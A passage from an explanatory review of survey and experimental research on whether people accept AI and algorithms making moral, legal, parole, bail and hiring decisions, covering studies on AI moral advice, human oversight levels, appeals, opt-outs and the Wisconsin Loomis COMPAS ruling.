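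People may also expect an AI to have the wrong values. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, even if it means killing one person to save five. In their last study, Myers and Everett described four unnamed advisers to 377 people and asked which was most likely to be an AI. Nearly half (49%) picked the one who always gave the utilitarian advice to kill, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People trusted that adviser less than the one who always refused to recommend killing. Everett, quoted in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, says trust depends on whether people are comfortable with the AI's moral reasoning as well as on its accuracy. None of the three explanations fully covers this worry, since a machine could be capable, conscious and fully accountable and still weigh lives in a way that people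 reject. But the worry does not explain all of the distrust, because the AI also lost trust when it recommended against killing.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer 20 real letters to The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. They first showed it one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would match. In a pilot study, a panel of experts (academics and clergy), a group of business students and a sample of the public judged the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the AI's answers and Appiah's about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked the AI's 57% of the time. Only the public showed a clear preference, choosing the AI's answer 60% of the time. The experts chose it 56% of the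 time and the students 51%, and neither figure differs reliably from an even split.

The second experiment tested what happens when people know the source. Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups:

- The first group saw only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27% of the letters.
- The second group read both answers, correctly labelled, and found the AI's more useful for 47% of the letters.
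- The third group read the same answers without labels and found the AI's more useful for 54%.

The labels therefore lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points, even though the wording of the advice did not change. With the labels on, people also rated Appiah's advice as more useful than the AI's, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Without them, the difference disappeared.

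The rise from 27% to 47% is larger but harder to interpret, because the question also changed. People were first asked whose advice they would like to receive, and then which of two answers was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change may account for some of the rise. People may also have underestimated the AI and changed their minds when they read its answers. For four of the letters, however, support for the AI fell after people read the answers. In these, Appiah had told the letter writer plainly what to do, while GPT-4 stayed abstract.

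Meincke and colleagues cautiously suggest letting people weigh an AI's arguments before they learn the source. That might be harmless in an advice column. In hiring, it would conflict with the notice that about three-quarters of Americans want, because it works by withholding the source. The letters were also about private matters such as infidelity or a stranger's unattended beach gear, and the writers could ignore the answers, whereas a prisoner cannot ignore a parole decision. The label's modest effect here may therefore underestimate the objection to a machine with real power.

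### One hundred uses of AI

All these experiments cover only a handful of scenarios. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100, from improving one's writing style to setting criminal sentences, in a survey of 589 Americans matched to the US population on sex, age and political affiliation. Each person judged 12 scenarios, ticking whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability, then rating how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, 6.01.

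The share of people who ticked each of the five qualities predicted a use's average acceptability. The researchers estimated a formula from 99 of the uses, applied it to the one left out, and repeated this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability. Predictions from risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people's moral objections go beyond weighing risks against benefits.

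The 91.4% refers to differences between the average scores of the 100 uses. It doesn't show that Americans agree about AI, because averaging removes the disagreement among the people who gave the scores. For example, AI sentencing might average 2.5 and AI scheduling 5.5, with opinions scattered widely around both. A formula that gave exactly those averages would explain all the variance between them, even if two neighbours were four points apart on sentencing.

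Eriksson and colleagues also report that differences between the uses account for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The formula therefore accounts for roughly a third of that variation (0.914 × 0.367 = 0.34). The rest includes differences between people judging the same use. A government could use such a formula to guess which uses will be unpopular on average, but not how much people will disagree about a particular use.

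Another reason for caution is that the same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To guard against this, the researchers measured each quality separately among those who found a use acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, and gave the two groups equal weight. The formula then explained 46.6% of the variance, about half as much as before. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were riskier and which reduced accountability more (correlations of 0.69 and 0.66), but hardly at all on which created more benefit (0.20), so much of the disagreement over AI may be about whether it does any good.

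The five qualities bear on all three explanations of the objection. Perceived risk is close to doubt about competence, and reduced accountability is close to the wish for someone answerable. "Unnatural" is vaguer, but people who feel that a machine has no place in a human decision would tick it. For uses by organisations, which include most of the morally consequential ones, each of these three qualities lowered acceptability independently of the others. Under the formula, the score would be 2.6 points lower if everyone ticked "unnatural" than if no one did. The same change would lower it by 1.6 points for risk and 1.0 for reduced accountability. For personal uses, reduced accountability made no significant difference, presumably because people who use AI for themselves don't have to answer to anyone else for it.

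### Checking rules and making moral choices

A machine can take part in a moral decision by checking whether somebody has followed rules that people have already made, without choosing what is right. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this moral compliance in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* In four of their five studies, participants read about a company that had either an AI or a human executive making sure it met ethical standards, such as those on the treatment of workers, and they preferred the company with the AI. Their intention to buy its running shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. The gap was wider for a bank, where a combined measure of approval and willingness to become a customer averaged 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive.

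Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to motives. In the bank study, participants suspected the executive of ulterior motives more than the AI (4.36 to 3.02), with good reason, since they had read that executives' pay depended on profit. An independent inspector on a fixed salary might have done much better. A further study of 601 people gives reason to doubt the motives explanation. Half the participants learned that the AI or the executive had previously put money before ethics. If motives explain the AI's advantage, this should have removed it. Instead, both lost about 1.3 points and the AI stayed about 0.3 ahead. The researchers reply that people still suspected the human more, which is true, but the experiment did not confirm their explanation as it was meant to.

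In the fifth study, Nyilasy and colleagues compared the two roles directly. They asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. So people found AI more suitable for enforcing moral rules than for making them, but on average they leaned towards the human in both roles. Opinion on enforcement was sharply divided. The standard deviation was 38 points, whereas answers spread evenly over the whole scale would give only 29, so many people must have chosen positions near one end or the other.

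Participants' explanations differed between the two roles. For enforcing rules, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, and 33% said that moral matters need a human. For making rules, 18% gave the first reason and 52% the second. These answers suggest that people object more to a machine using discretion on a moral question than to its being involved at all.

Louisiana's parole cut-off may not belong on the acceptable side, even though the legislature chose the rule and the score only applies it, because participants were judging checks on companies with a reason to cheat. A prisoner barred by a score may want someone who can look at the case and decide that the rule shouldn't settle it, which is the same discretion that makes people uneasy in a machine.

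### Competence, minds and answerability

Doubt about the machine's competence accounts for the largest shift in any of these experiments. The share of people choosing the machine rose from 7% to 72% when it had the better record and people could see both records at once. Such doubt would also explain why support for GPT-4's advice rose after people had read some of it. If it were the whole explanation, people would object less as AI improved. Objections would fade fastest where results are easy to compare, as in diagnosis, and more slowly in parole, where only the predictive part of the decision has a success rate.

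But competence cannot fully explain people's objections. More than a quarter of participants kept the worse doctor, and a label reduced support for advice of the same quality. The national surveys also support this conclusion, since many people who rate AI highly at choosing job candidates would still not let it hire alone. So do hiring experiments, in which applicants value the procedure at every error rate tested.

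If people think that only a being with a mind may decide, greater accuracy should not weaken their objection. It would weaken only as they came to believe that machines understand and feel. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, found signs of this view when they asked 197 people to explain their judgments of ten possible uses, such as an AI lawyer or an AI primary school teacher. Those who rejected a use were more likely than those who accepted it to argue from a rule, for instance that having AI do the job would be inherently wrong. Some regarded empathy as essential to being human and missing from AI, and greater accuracy does not answer either argument.

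Most people, though, do not seem to treat the rule as absolute, since 72% gave a child's surgery to a computer. They apparently see the lack of a mind as a serious drawback that saving enough lives can outweigh. Experiments that make people choose between better performance and a human decision-maker can show how much better the machine has to be. Part of the drawback may also shrink. Bigman and Gray's participants rated "statistics-based" computers in 2018, years before chatbots could argue a case in plain language. People who use chatbots now might rate them higher on thinking but hardly any higher on feeling. If so, the objection should weaken more for parole, where thinking accounted for most of the measured effect, than for drone strikes, where feeling mattered more.

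If people object because they want someone to be answerable, they could still object to an accurate, conscious machine when nobody had to answer for its decisions. The objection could also fade without any technical progress if a law named a responsible official and let the affected person challenge the result. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Reduced accountability makes organisational uses of AI less acceptable to people, and Danes ranked human responsibility first among the protections they wanted in medical diagnosis. Myers and Everett's participants blamed people more for following an AI's advice, so they did not think a machine's recommendation excuses the person who acts on it.

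None of these experiments changed who was answerable while keeping the decision-maker the same. To separate the desire for answerability from the belief that moral decisions need a mind, researchers could compare a machine overseen by a named official, who must explain its decisions and is liable for its mistakes, with an anonymous human who does not have to explain decisions. People who mainly want someone answerable should prefer the machine, while people who think moral decisions need a mind should prefer the human. Until someone runs such a test, it will remain unclear how much an explanation and an appeal would satisfy the demand for a human decision. Publishing success rates should reassure people more about medical decisions, where the evidence that competence matters is strongest, than about parole decisions.

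## Bail, policing, school places and refugee placement

Most of Bigman and Gray's participants judged either a human or a machine. But a police force or school that buys prediction software usually keeps an official in charge, who may review every case from scratch or hardly look at any. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested how much the official's level of involvement affects how fair people think the procedure is.

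### Four amounts of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where an immigration officer should place a refugee. The decisions depended on predictions of violent assaults, of the applicant's chance of graduating and of the refugee's chance of finding work. Participants read about one of four procedures, assigned at random and the same in all three scenarios:

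- **Human only** (401 people): an official analyses the case material, assesses the risk or chance of success, and has discretion in the decision.
- **High human involvement** (397 people): an algorithm analyses the material and gives the official its assessment. The decision "will never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the official always does a separate analysis before deciding.
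- **Low human involvement** (401 people): the official gets the same assessment, but the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The official analyses the material only in some cases, while keeping discretion in all of them.
- **Machine only** (399 people): the algorithm decides, and the official cannot override it.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the procedure was and how accurate they expected its predictions to be. They didn't learn how any case turned out.

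| Procedure | Fairness: police searches | Fairness: school admission | Fairness: refugee placement | Fairness: average | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| High human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine only | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

On average, people rated machine prediction with high human involvement fairest and full automation least fair, though even full automation scored above the midpoint of 4. The human-only procedure and the mostly machine-led one differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. The gap between the best and worst procedures was 0.56 points, or about a third of a standard deviation if we use the 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their calculations. Bigman and Gray's gap for driving was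 more than four times as large. People may react more strongly to life-and-death choices than to predictions about graduation or work.

The human-only and mostly machine-led procedures scored almost the same overall, but the gap varied across the three decisions. The human-only procedure scored 0.29 points higher for school admission, a statistically reliable difference, and 0.23 points lower for police searches, a difference that could be due to chance. A study of three decisions like school admission would probably have found a clear preference for the human-only procedure.

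Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the low score for human police reflects lost trust after cases of brutality such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers. People seem to compare a machine with the particular officials it would replace. The school also had the advantage that an admissions board made the decision rather than one officer.

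Low human involvement is close to nominal review. High involvement scored 0.56 points above full automation and low involvement only 0.20 above it, so almost two-thirds of the benefit disappeared when the official no longer looked at every case. Participants could react to this difference because the description stated how often the official looked, which a real applicant would rarely know.

### What expected accuracy explains

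Participants expected the procedure with high human involvement to be the most accurate. Its advantage over the human-only procedure shrank and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy. Much of the preference for an advised official may therefore come from the belief that two analyses are better than one. The experiment didn't include a procedure in which two officials analysed each case separately, so it can't show whether people valued the algorithm or just a second opinion.

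By contrast, adjusting for expected accuracy barely changed the objection to full automation. People expected the machine alone to be about as accurate as the human alone, yet rated it less fair. This agrees with the evidence from moral dilemmas that doubts about competence don't fully explain the objection. But participants rated only how accurately the machine would predict, not how well it would judge whether the risk justifies searching everybody in the street.

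The sample was also about 63% male, and nearly four in five participants had at least a four-year degree. Another 363 people failed an attention check and could not take part. The comparison between procedures is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but the favorable scores for all four may not hold for the whole country.

### Choosing by performance

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 Americans, volunteers selected to resemble the population. Some considered pretrial release (whether a defendant should await trial in jail or be released), and others considered bank loans. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers and saw how well each decision-maker performed. Depending on the group, a pair contained two humans, two algorithms or one of each.

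Each profile gave three performance figures. The first was the harm from excessive leniency, measured as the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release or of borrowers who defaulted. The other two were the false positive rates for white people and for minorities, meaning the percentages wrongly held in jail or refused a loan. The gap between those two rates measured unfairness, and participants could calculate it, but the profile didn't show it.

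The table gives the change in a decision-maker's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, when each figure rises by one point.

| Performance measure | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positive rate, minorities | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| False positive rate, white people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

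The order is the same for both decisions, with crime or default counting most and the racial gap least. The estimates for pretrial release show how little weight the gap had:

Closing a 20-point racial gap: 20 × 0.2 = 4 points

Cutting both false positive rates by 3 points: 3 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 4.2 points

People therefore valued the complete removal of a large racial gap about as much as a small reduction in wrongful detention for everyone.

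Participants who had to choose between a human and an algorithm picked the human judge about 54% of the time for pretrial release and the human bank manager about 52% of the time for loans, leads of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. Performance figures for humans and algorithms came from the same ranges, so better performance cannot explain the preference. An algorithm could make up the difference in pretrial release if its crime rate was 8 points lower than that of an otherwise identical judge. Treating the races more equally would not be enough, even if the algorithm reduced the racial gap in treatment from the maximum of 40 points to zero.

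### Two opposed groups

These averages combine people who lean in opposite directions. Bansak and Paulson also asked which type of decision-maker is fairer in the real world and which is better at keeping crime or defaults low. The table covers people who gave the same answer to both questions.

| Real-world belief | Share, pretrial release | Picked their favoured type | Share, loans | Picked their favoured type |
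|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are fairer and more effective | 33% | 56% | 38% | 54% |
| Humans are fairer and more effective | 40% | 63% | 30% | 59% |

The remaining participants thought one type was fairer and the other more effective. For loans, more people preferred algorithms, but the average still favoured humans because those who preferred humans did so more strongly.

Neither group always followed its preference. Even those who thought humans better on both counts chose the algorithm in 37% of the pretrial comparisons, presumably when its figures were clearly better. The averages could still include a few people who always choose a human and many who decide mostly by the figures. Beliefs about performance also may not cause the preference, since someone who dislikes the idea of a machine jailing people may be more inclined to say that judges do it better.

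Republicans favoured the human judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. That difference may have changed, since Rutgers later found a reversal in the two parties' confidence in AI.

### Equal treatment in principle and in practice

When asked directly about pretrial release, 26% of Bansak and Paulson's participants named fairness between groups as their top priority, compared with 20% who named a low false positive rate. But their choices gave more weight to a low false positive rate than to fairness. Some may have endorsed fairness because it seemed the respectable answer, and others may not have worked out the gap between the groups' rates. However, people who took longer over the survey gave the gap no more weight than those who hurried, and graduates gave it no more than non-graduates, which counts against the second explanation.

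Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, found a similar limit. Support for algorithms designed to affect groups equally fell sharply as the accuracy gap between them and the more accurate alternative grew. The Danish survey, in which non-discrimination ranked first, involved no such trade-off. People may want a bias audit and still object if it leads to a less accurate system.

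Concerns about discrimination can still matter a great deal in a campaign. In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Under cash bail, defendants pay a deposit to go free before trial. Bansak and Paulson describe a roughly $10 million opposition campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. The vote is rare evidence of what people do when the result is binding, but it doesn't isolate their view of algorithms, because voters had to accept or reject the whole reform and some may have wanted to keep cash bail.

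### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people dislike full automation for reasons other than accuracy. Bansak and Paulson, however, attribute the preference for humans mainly to people who think humans perform better. Their results seem to conflict sharply on how much performance matters.

Both experiments find a small preference for humans, of about the same size. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment it is 0.25 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. In Bansak and Paulson's it is 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release, or about 0.15 standard deviations, because a choice between two equally likely options has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since the first experiment measures fairness and the second measures choices. In both, the preference remains when people have no reason, on average, to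 expect the machine to perform worse.

Averaging explains part of the apparent conflict. If a third of people think algorithms are better and slightly more think humans are, average expected accuracy will be almost the same for both, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found. Expected accuracy then cannot explain the average difference in perceived fairness, even though it may strongly affect each person's preference.

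The way a study presents information also affects people's answers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described one procedure to each participant and gave no error rates, so people had to rely on their own assumptions, which can be pessimistic. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* found that respondents guessed about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong and said they would accept far fewer errors. Bansak and Paulson showed two sets of figures side by side, which invites comparison. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiments, success rates also had more effect when people saw them side by side.

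Finally, Bansak and Paulson did not include the option of a judge advised by an algorithm, the arrangement that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fairest. People who wanted that arrangement had to choose between a judge and an algorithm, so their choices can't show how strongly they would have favoured it.

### Students who preferred the algorithm

In some experiments, most participants prefer a machine to make the decision. For *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through the University of Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens in three ways: by luck in a coin toss, by effort in a timed task of counting zeros, and by talent in a puzzle from an intelligence test. These players were then paired, and a third party could redistribute their tokens. For each source of income, the third party could leave the tokens alone, share them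 equally or move them to one player.

Before this happened, players said whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to decide. The human was an uninvolved stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm drew on a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said what would be fair. For example, if one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm left them there with a probability of 76%.

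Players chose the algorithm 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan suspected that people wanted to avoid a biased human, so they told some players and decision-makers which of two paintings everyone in the group preferred. Earlier research had shown that people can favour others who share even a trivial preference like this. Players given this information chose the algorithm 64% of the time, so fear of bias doesn't seem to explain its popularity. However, a shared taste in paintings is a much weaker source of bias than race or sex.

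When players later saw the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for how the decision had treated them, and were slightly more satisfied with those decisions. Inconsistency had a much larger effect. Decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness scored 1.4 points lower, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and the humans 3%, because the algorithm drew a separate answer for each source of income and could apply one principle to luck and another to effort.

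This algorithm was in effect a summary of several hundred people's moral opinions, so its supporters may have preferred the judgment of many people to that of one stranger, rather than preferring a machine to a person. Chugunova and Luhan note that players who disliked risk were no more likely to choose it, which suggests that supporters weren't mainly worried about getting an individual with eccentric views. They could still have thought that a common view of fairness was more legitimate.

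The result shows that people don't reject machines just because a decision is moral, since dividing income according to luck, effort and talent is a question of what people deserve. But players received only €8.72 on average, so the decision could not seriously affect anyone's life. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) finds that consumers considering a range of decisions about themselves also preferred algorithms, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced this preference. Neither result shows that people would let an algorithm make a decision about someone's liberty.

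### More trust, less control

Governments often defend automation as a way to save time and money. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested that argument on 1,201 people in Britain. For each of three tasks (tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment for bail), participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. One described how people do the work now, and another AI doing it with clear benefits. The other three listed the same benefits but each added a problem: government would become dependent on AI, the decisions would be hard to challenge, or nobody could see how the AI reached them.

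Reading about the benefits of AI raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised their feeling of losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50. Both effects appeared in all three subject areas. Of those who read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about beneficial AI, perhaps because many in the second group thought the AI described was already enough.

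No participants read about human officials working more efficiently, so the rise in trust may come from better service and have little to do with AI. The trust measure also covered whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which people would naturally rate higher after reading about a faster service. The loss of control is harder to dismiss, because it rose even though the description was favourable.

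Any of the three problems lowered trust below its level under human officials. People's sense of having lost control rose to 5.36 when decisions were hard to challenge and to 5.43 with each of the other two problems. In these cases, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI. In a pilot survey of 301 people, those who read that decisions were hard to challenge were less likely to believe they could contest unfair treatment by the state.

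People reacted badly when they learned that appeals and explanations were missing, but this is not strong evidence for either safeguard. The three problems had almost equal effects, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. The experiment shows that taking away the ability to challenge a decision does harm, but not how much of the lost control an appeal would restore, because Wuttke and colleagues did not describe an AI system with a good appeal process.

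### Legal advice and settlements in Germany

AI can have several roles in courts and legal disputes short of passing sentence. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, using quotas for age, sex and education. Respondents read a story about a landlord and a tenant who both ask generative AI about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge.

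Respondents then rated how far they agreed that the benefits of each use outweigh the risks, from 1 to 5. The averages were almost the same, 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly above the midpoint of 3. This is surprising because a person can ignore a chatbot's advice, whereas the mediation takes the place of a judge. But the story was about rent, and several respondents regarded it as a simple case. Kieslich and colleagues also use "mediation" to cover anything from a non-binding recommendation to a binding decision, so respondents may have pictured the AI having very different powers.

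People worried most about errors in both uses. For mediation, the lack of a human element came second, and the main expected benefit was saving time. When respondents explained their ratings, many attached conditions to their acceptance:

- Some wanted a human to check the AI's work, or lawyers to remain available in the background.
- One would let AI assess the facts and help the parties settle, but in court "it is ultimately the judge who must decide".
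- Others would confine it to simple disputes or use it only for basic information before seeing a lawyer.
- A few thought that clear legal and ethical rules could control the risks.

Kieslich and colleagues analysed these explanations by theme and didn't count how many people set each condition. Some respondents rejected AI outright, while others hoped it would be more neutral than a judge. The answers therefore show which conditions matter to people, but not whether most Germans would accept AI mediation if a judge made the final decision.

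Those who thought AI recommendations fair and trustworthy were more willing to accept the risks. Their opinion of the German legal system made no significant difference, so respondents did not seem to favour AI because they distrusted the courts. Everything the researchers measured, including age, education and use of AI, explained only 11% of the variation in either rating. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that legal AI should for now run alongside existing services rather than replace them. People could then still turn to a human, much as they can with an opt-out. The European Union's AI Act already treats mediation of this kind as a high-risk use.

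### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged an arrangement much like the one Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fairest. He had pleaded guilty to two charges, and the report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. Judge Scott Horne denied him probation and, as ProPublica reported, said that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Loomis argued that relying on a secret formula he could not challenge violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

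All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Law Journal (2016) summarised the rule as allowing judges to use such scores as long as they also consider other factors. The court held that the score could not determine the sentence, and it required future reports to include written warnings with the scores. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the warnings had to set out the tool's "limitations and cautions", including concerns about race and the fact that it had not been calibrated for Wisconsin's population.

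So a human made the final decision about Loomis, at least formally, and he had notice of the scores and could see them. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the State also argued that he could check the answers behind the scores and contest any errors. This helps protect against a wrong date of birth or somebody else's arrest on his record.

Neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program turned those answers into a score. If the formula gave too much weight to age, for instance, Loomis could not have shown it. His appeal concerned whether the judge could lawfully use the score and did not reopen the question of how dangerous he was. The ruling gave defendants no right to opt out of the assessment. It warned of possible racial bias but did not require a bias audit before the program could be used, and Wisconsin had not yet completed its own validation study.

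The warnings, which are mainly for the judge, give a reason to doubt a score but no way to work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high. Whether officials correct bad scores in practice is a separate question. The warnings could even make the process feel worse for defendants, because they disclose, without removing, much the same opacity that reduced trust and perceived control among Wuttke and colleagues' participants.

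The ruling bars judges from relying on the score alone, so it meets the main condition that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described as high human involvement. But their participants also read that the official always did a separate analysis. A defendant can't tell whether a judge has done a separate analysis unless the judge explains it. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote separately that a judge who considers a risk score must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. An appeal court could then see how the judge weighed the score, even if the formula behind it stayed secret.

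## Hiring decisions and what applicants want from them

Many employers let software reject job applications before anyone reads them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) cite a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Among those whose companies had recruitment software, over 90% said it filtered or ranked applicants. And 88% agreed that qualified people are screened out when their CVs don't fit the job description exactly.

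Researchers can survey the people that AI hiring systems evaluate, which is hard to do with parole. Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 Americans looking for work, three-quarters of whom said an AI system had evaluated them before. The researchers wanted to know which features make such a system acceptable to applicants, and whether the answer changes when the system makes more mistakes.

### Six features of a hiring system

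In this conjoint experiment, each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems had six features, which varied randomly and independently. The table gives each feature's average marginal component effect in percentage points.

| Feature | Versions shown | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI decides alone | baseline |
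| | AI screens applicants first, human decides | +25.7 |
| | AI suggests, human decides | +28.7 |
| Error rate | 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | +28.5 for a cut from 30% to 10% |
| Appeal (human re-review after a rejection) | available or not | +15.6 |
| Opt-out (human evaluation from the start) | available or not | +12.9 |
| Explanation | meaningful explanation or none | +12.8 |
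| Independent bias audit | available or not | +6.8 |

Respondents picked systems in which a human decides after AI suggestions 60% of the time, and systems in which the AI decides alone 32% of the time. Bansak and Paulson found a much smaller preference for a human judge in pretrial release (7.6 points), but their judge had no AI advice and their participants were choosing for other people. Either difference could explain the larger effect here, as could the change from pretrial release to hiring.

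The bias audit came last, whereas the Danes in Holm and colleagues' survey put knowing that a system does not discriminate first. But the Danes were rating a result, and an audit means only that somebody has checked. Respondents making a forced choice also often had to give up something else to get the audit.

Respondents made little distinction between the two arrangements that involve a human. When AI screens first, the human chooses only among the applicants who pass, so the AI alone rejects the rest. Yet this arrangement kept about 90% of the advantage of the one in which the AI only makes suggestions. Some respondents may have missed the difference, because the label they saw, "AI screens applicants first, human decides", omits the fact that the human never sees the rejected applicants. An employer could probably gain much of the goodwill that comes with a human decision while letting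 software make most of the rejections.

### Accuracy against a human decision

Suppose an applicant must choose between a system in which AI decides alone and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and one in which a human decides after AI suggestions but 30% are wrongly rejected. The other four features are the same. If the effects simply add up, the share choosing the human's system is:

50 + 28.7 − 28.5 = 50.2%

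The two systems would therefore be chosen almost equally often, even though one makes three times as many mistakes. Wang and colleagues reproduce a screen showing nearly the same pair, except that the human's system also gave a meaningful explanation. Adding 12.8 percentage points for the explanation raises that system's expected share of choices to 63%.

Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that applicants would accept 20 more points of error to get a human decision, because the effects are not marginal rates of substitution, the amounts of one thing a person would give up to get more of another. Each effect is an average over people who may want different things. Suppose half the respondents looked only at the error rate and the other half only at who decides. The pair above would still split evenly, but the first half would accept no extra errors to get a human and the second half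 would accept any number. The researchers' conclusion that the cut in errors is "worth about as much as" adding a human is therefore true of average choices, but may not be true of any particular applicant.

The real respondents were probably less divided than that. About 77% chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, and choices varied between respondents only slightly more than in a simulation where everyone had the same preference. The effect of including a human was a little larger among women (28.9 points) than men (25.3), and experience of AI evaluation made no significant difference to it. But eight choices per person are too few to measure anyone's individual preference well.

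The same arithmetic can compare different ways of giving applicants access to a human. Take an AI that decides alone but allows both an appeal and an opt-out, and compare it with a human who decides after AI suggestions and allows neither. With equal error rates, the share choosing the AI's system is:

50 + 15.6 + 12.9 − 28.7 = 49.8%

So respondents chose systems that gave applicants a right to reach a human, before or after the decision, about as often as systems in which a human decided every case. The national surveys found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI hire unsupervised, but some of the people who object to full automation might mind it less if they could opt out. However, respondents choosing between systems had to pick one from each pair, so they may have disliked even the systems they chose most often.

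### Are safeguards only for correcting mistakes?

People could want an appeal because it might reverse a wrong decision. They could also want it because being heard means being treated as someone who matters, whatever the result. Research on procedural fairness supports both explanations, and Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to tell them apart.

If an appeal matters only because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more when there are more mistakes. Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, they would help 5 if the system wrongly rejects 10% and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30%. An applicant who cared only about getting a wrongful rejection reversed would have three times as much reason to want an appeal from the less accurate system.

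The effect of an appeal was 15.0 points at a 10% error rate and almost exactly the same at 30%. A small change could simply mean that the study was too imprecise to detect a larger one, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided to treat a change of up to 5 points in either direction (0.05 on the probability scale) as negligible. A safeguard passed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay within those limits.

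| Feature | Change in effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | yes |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | no |

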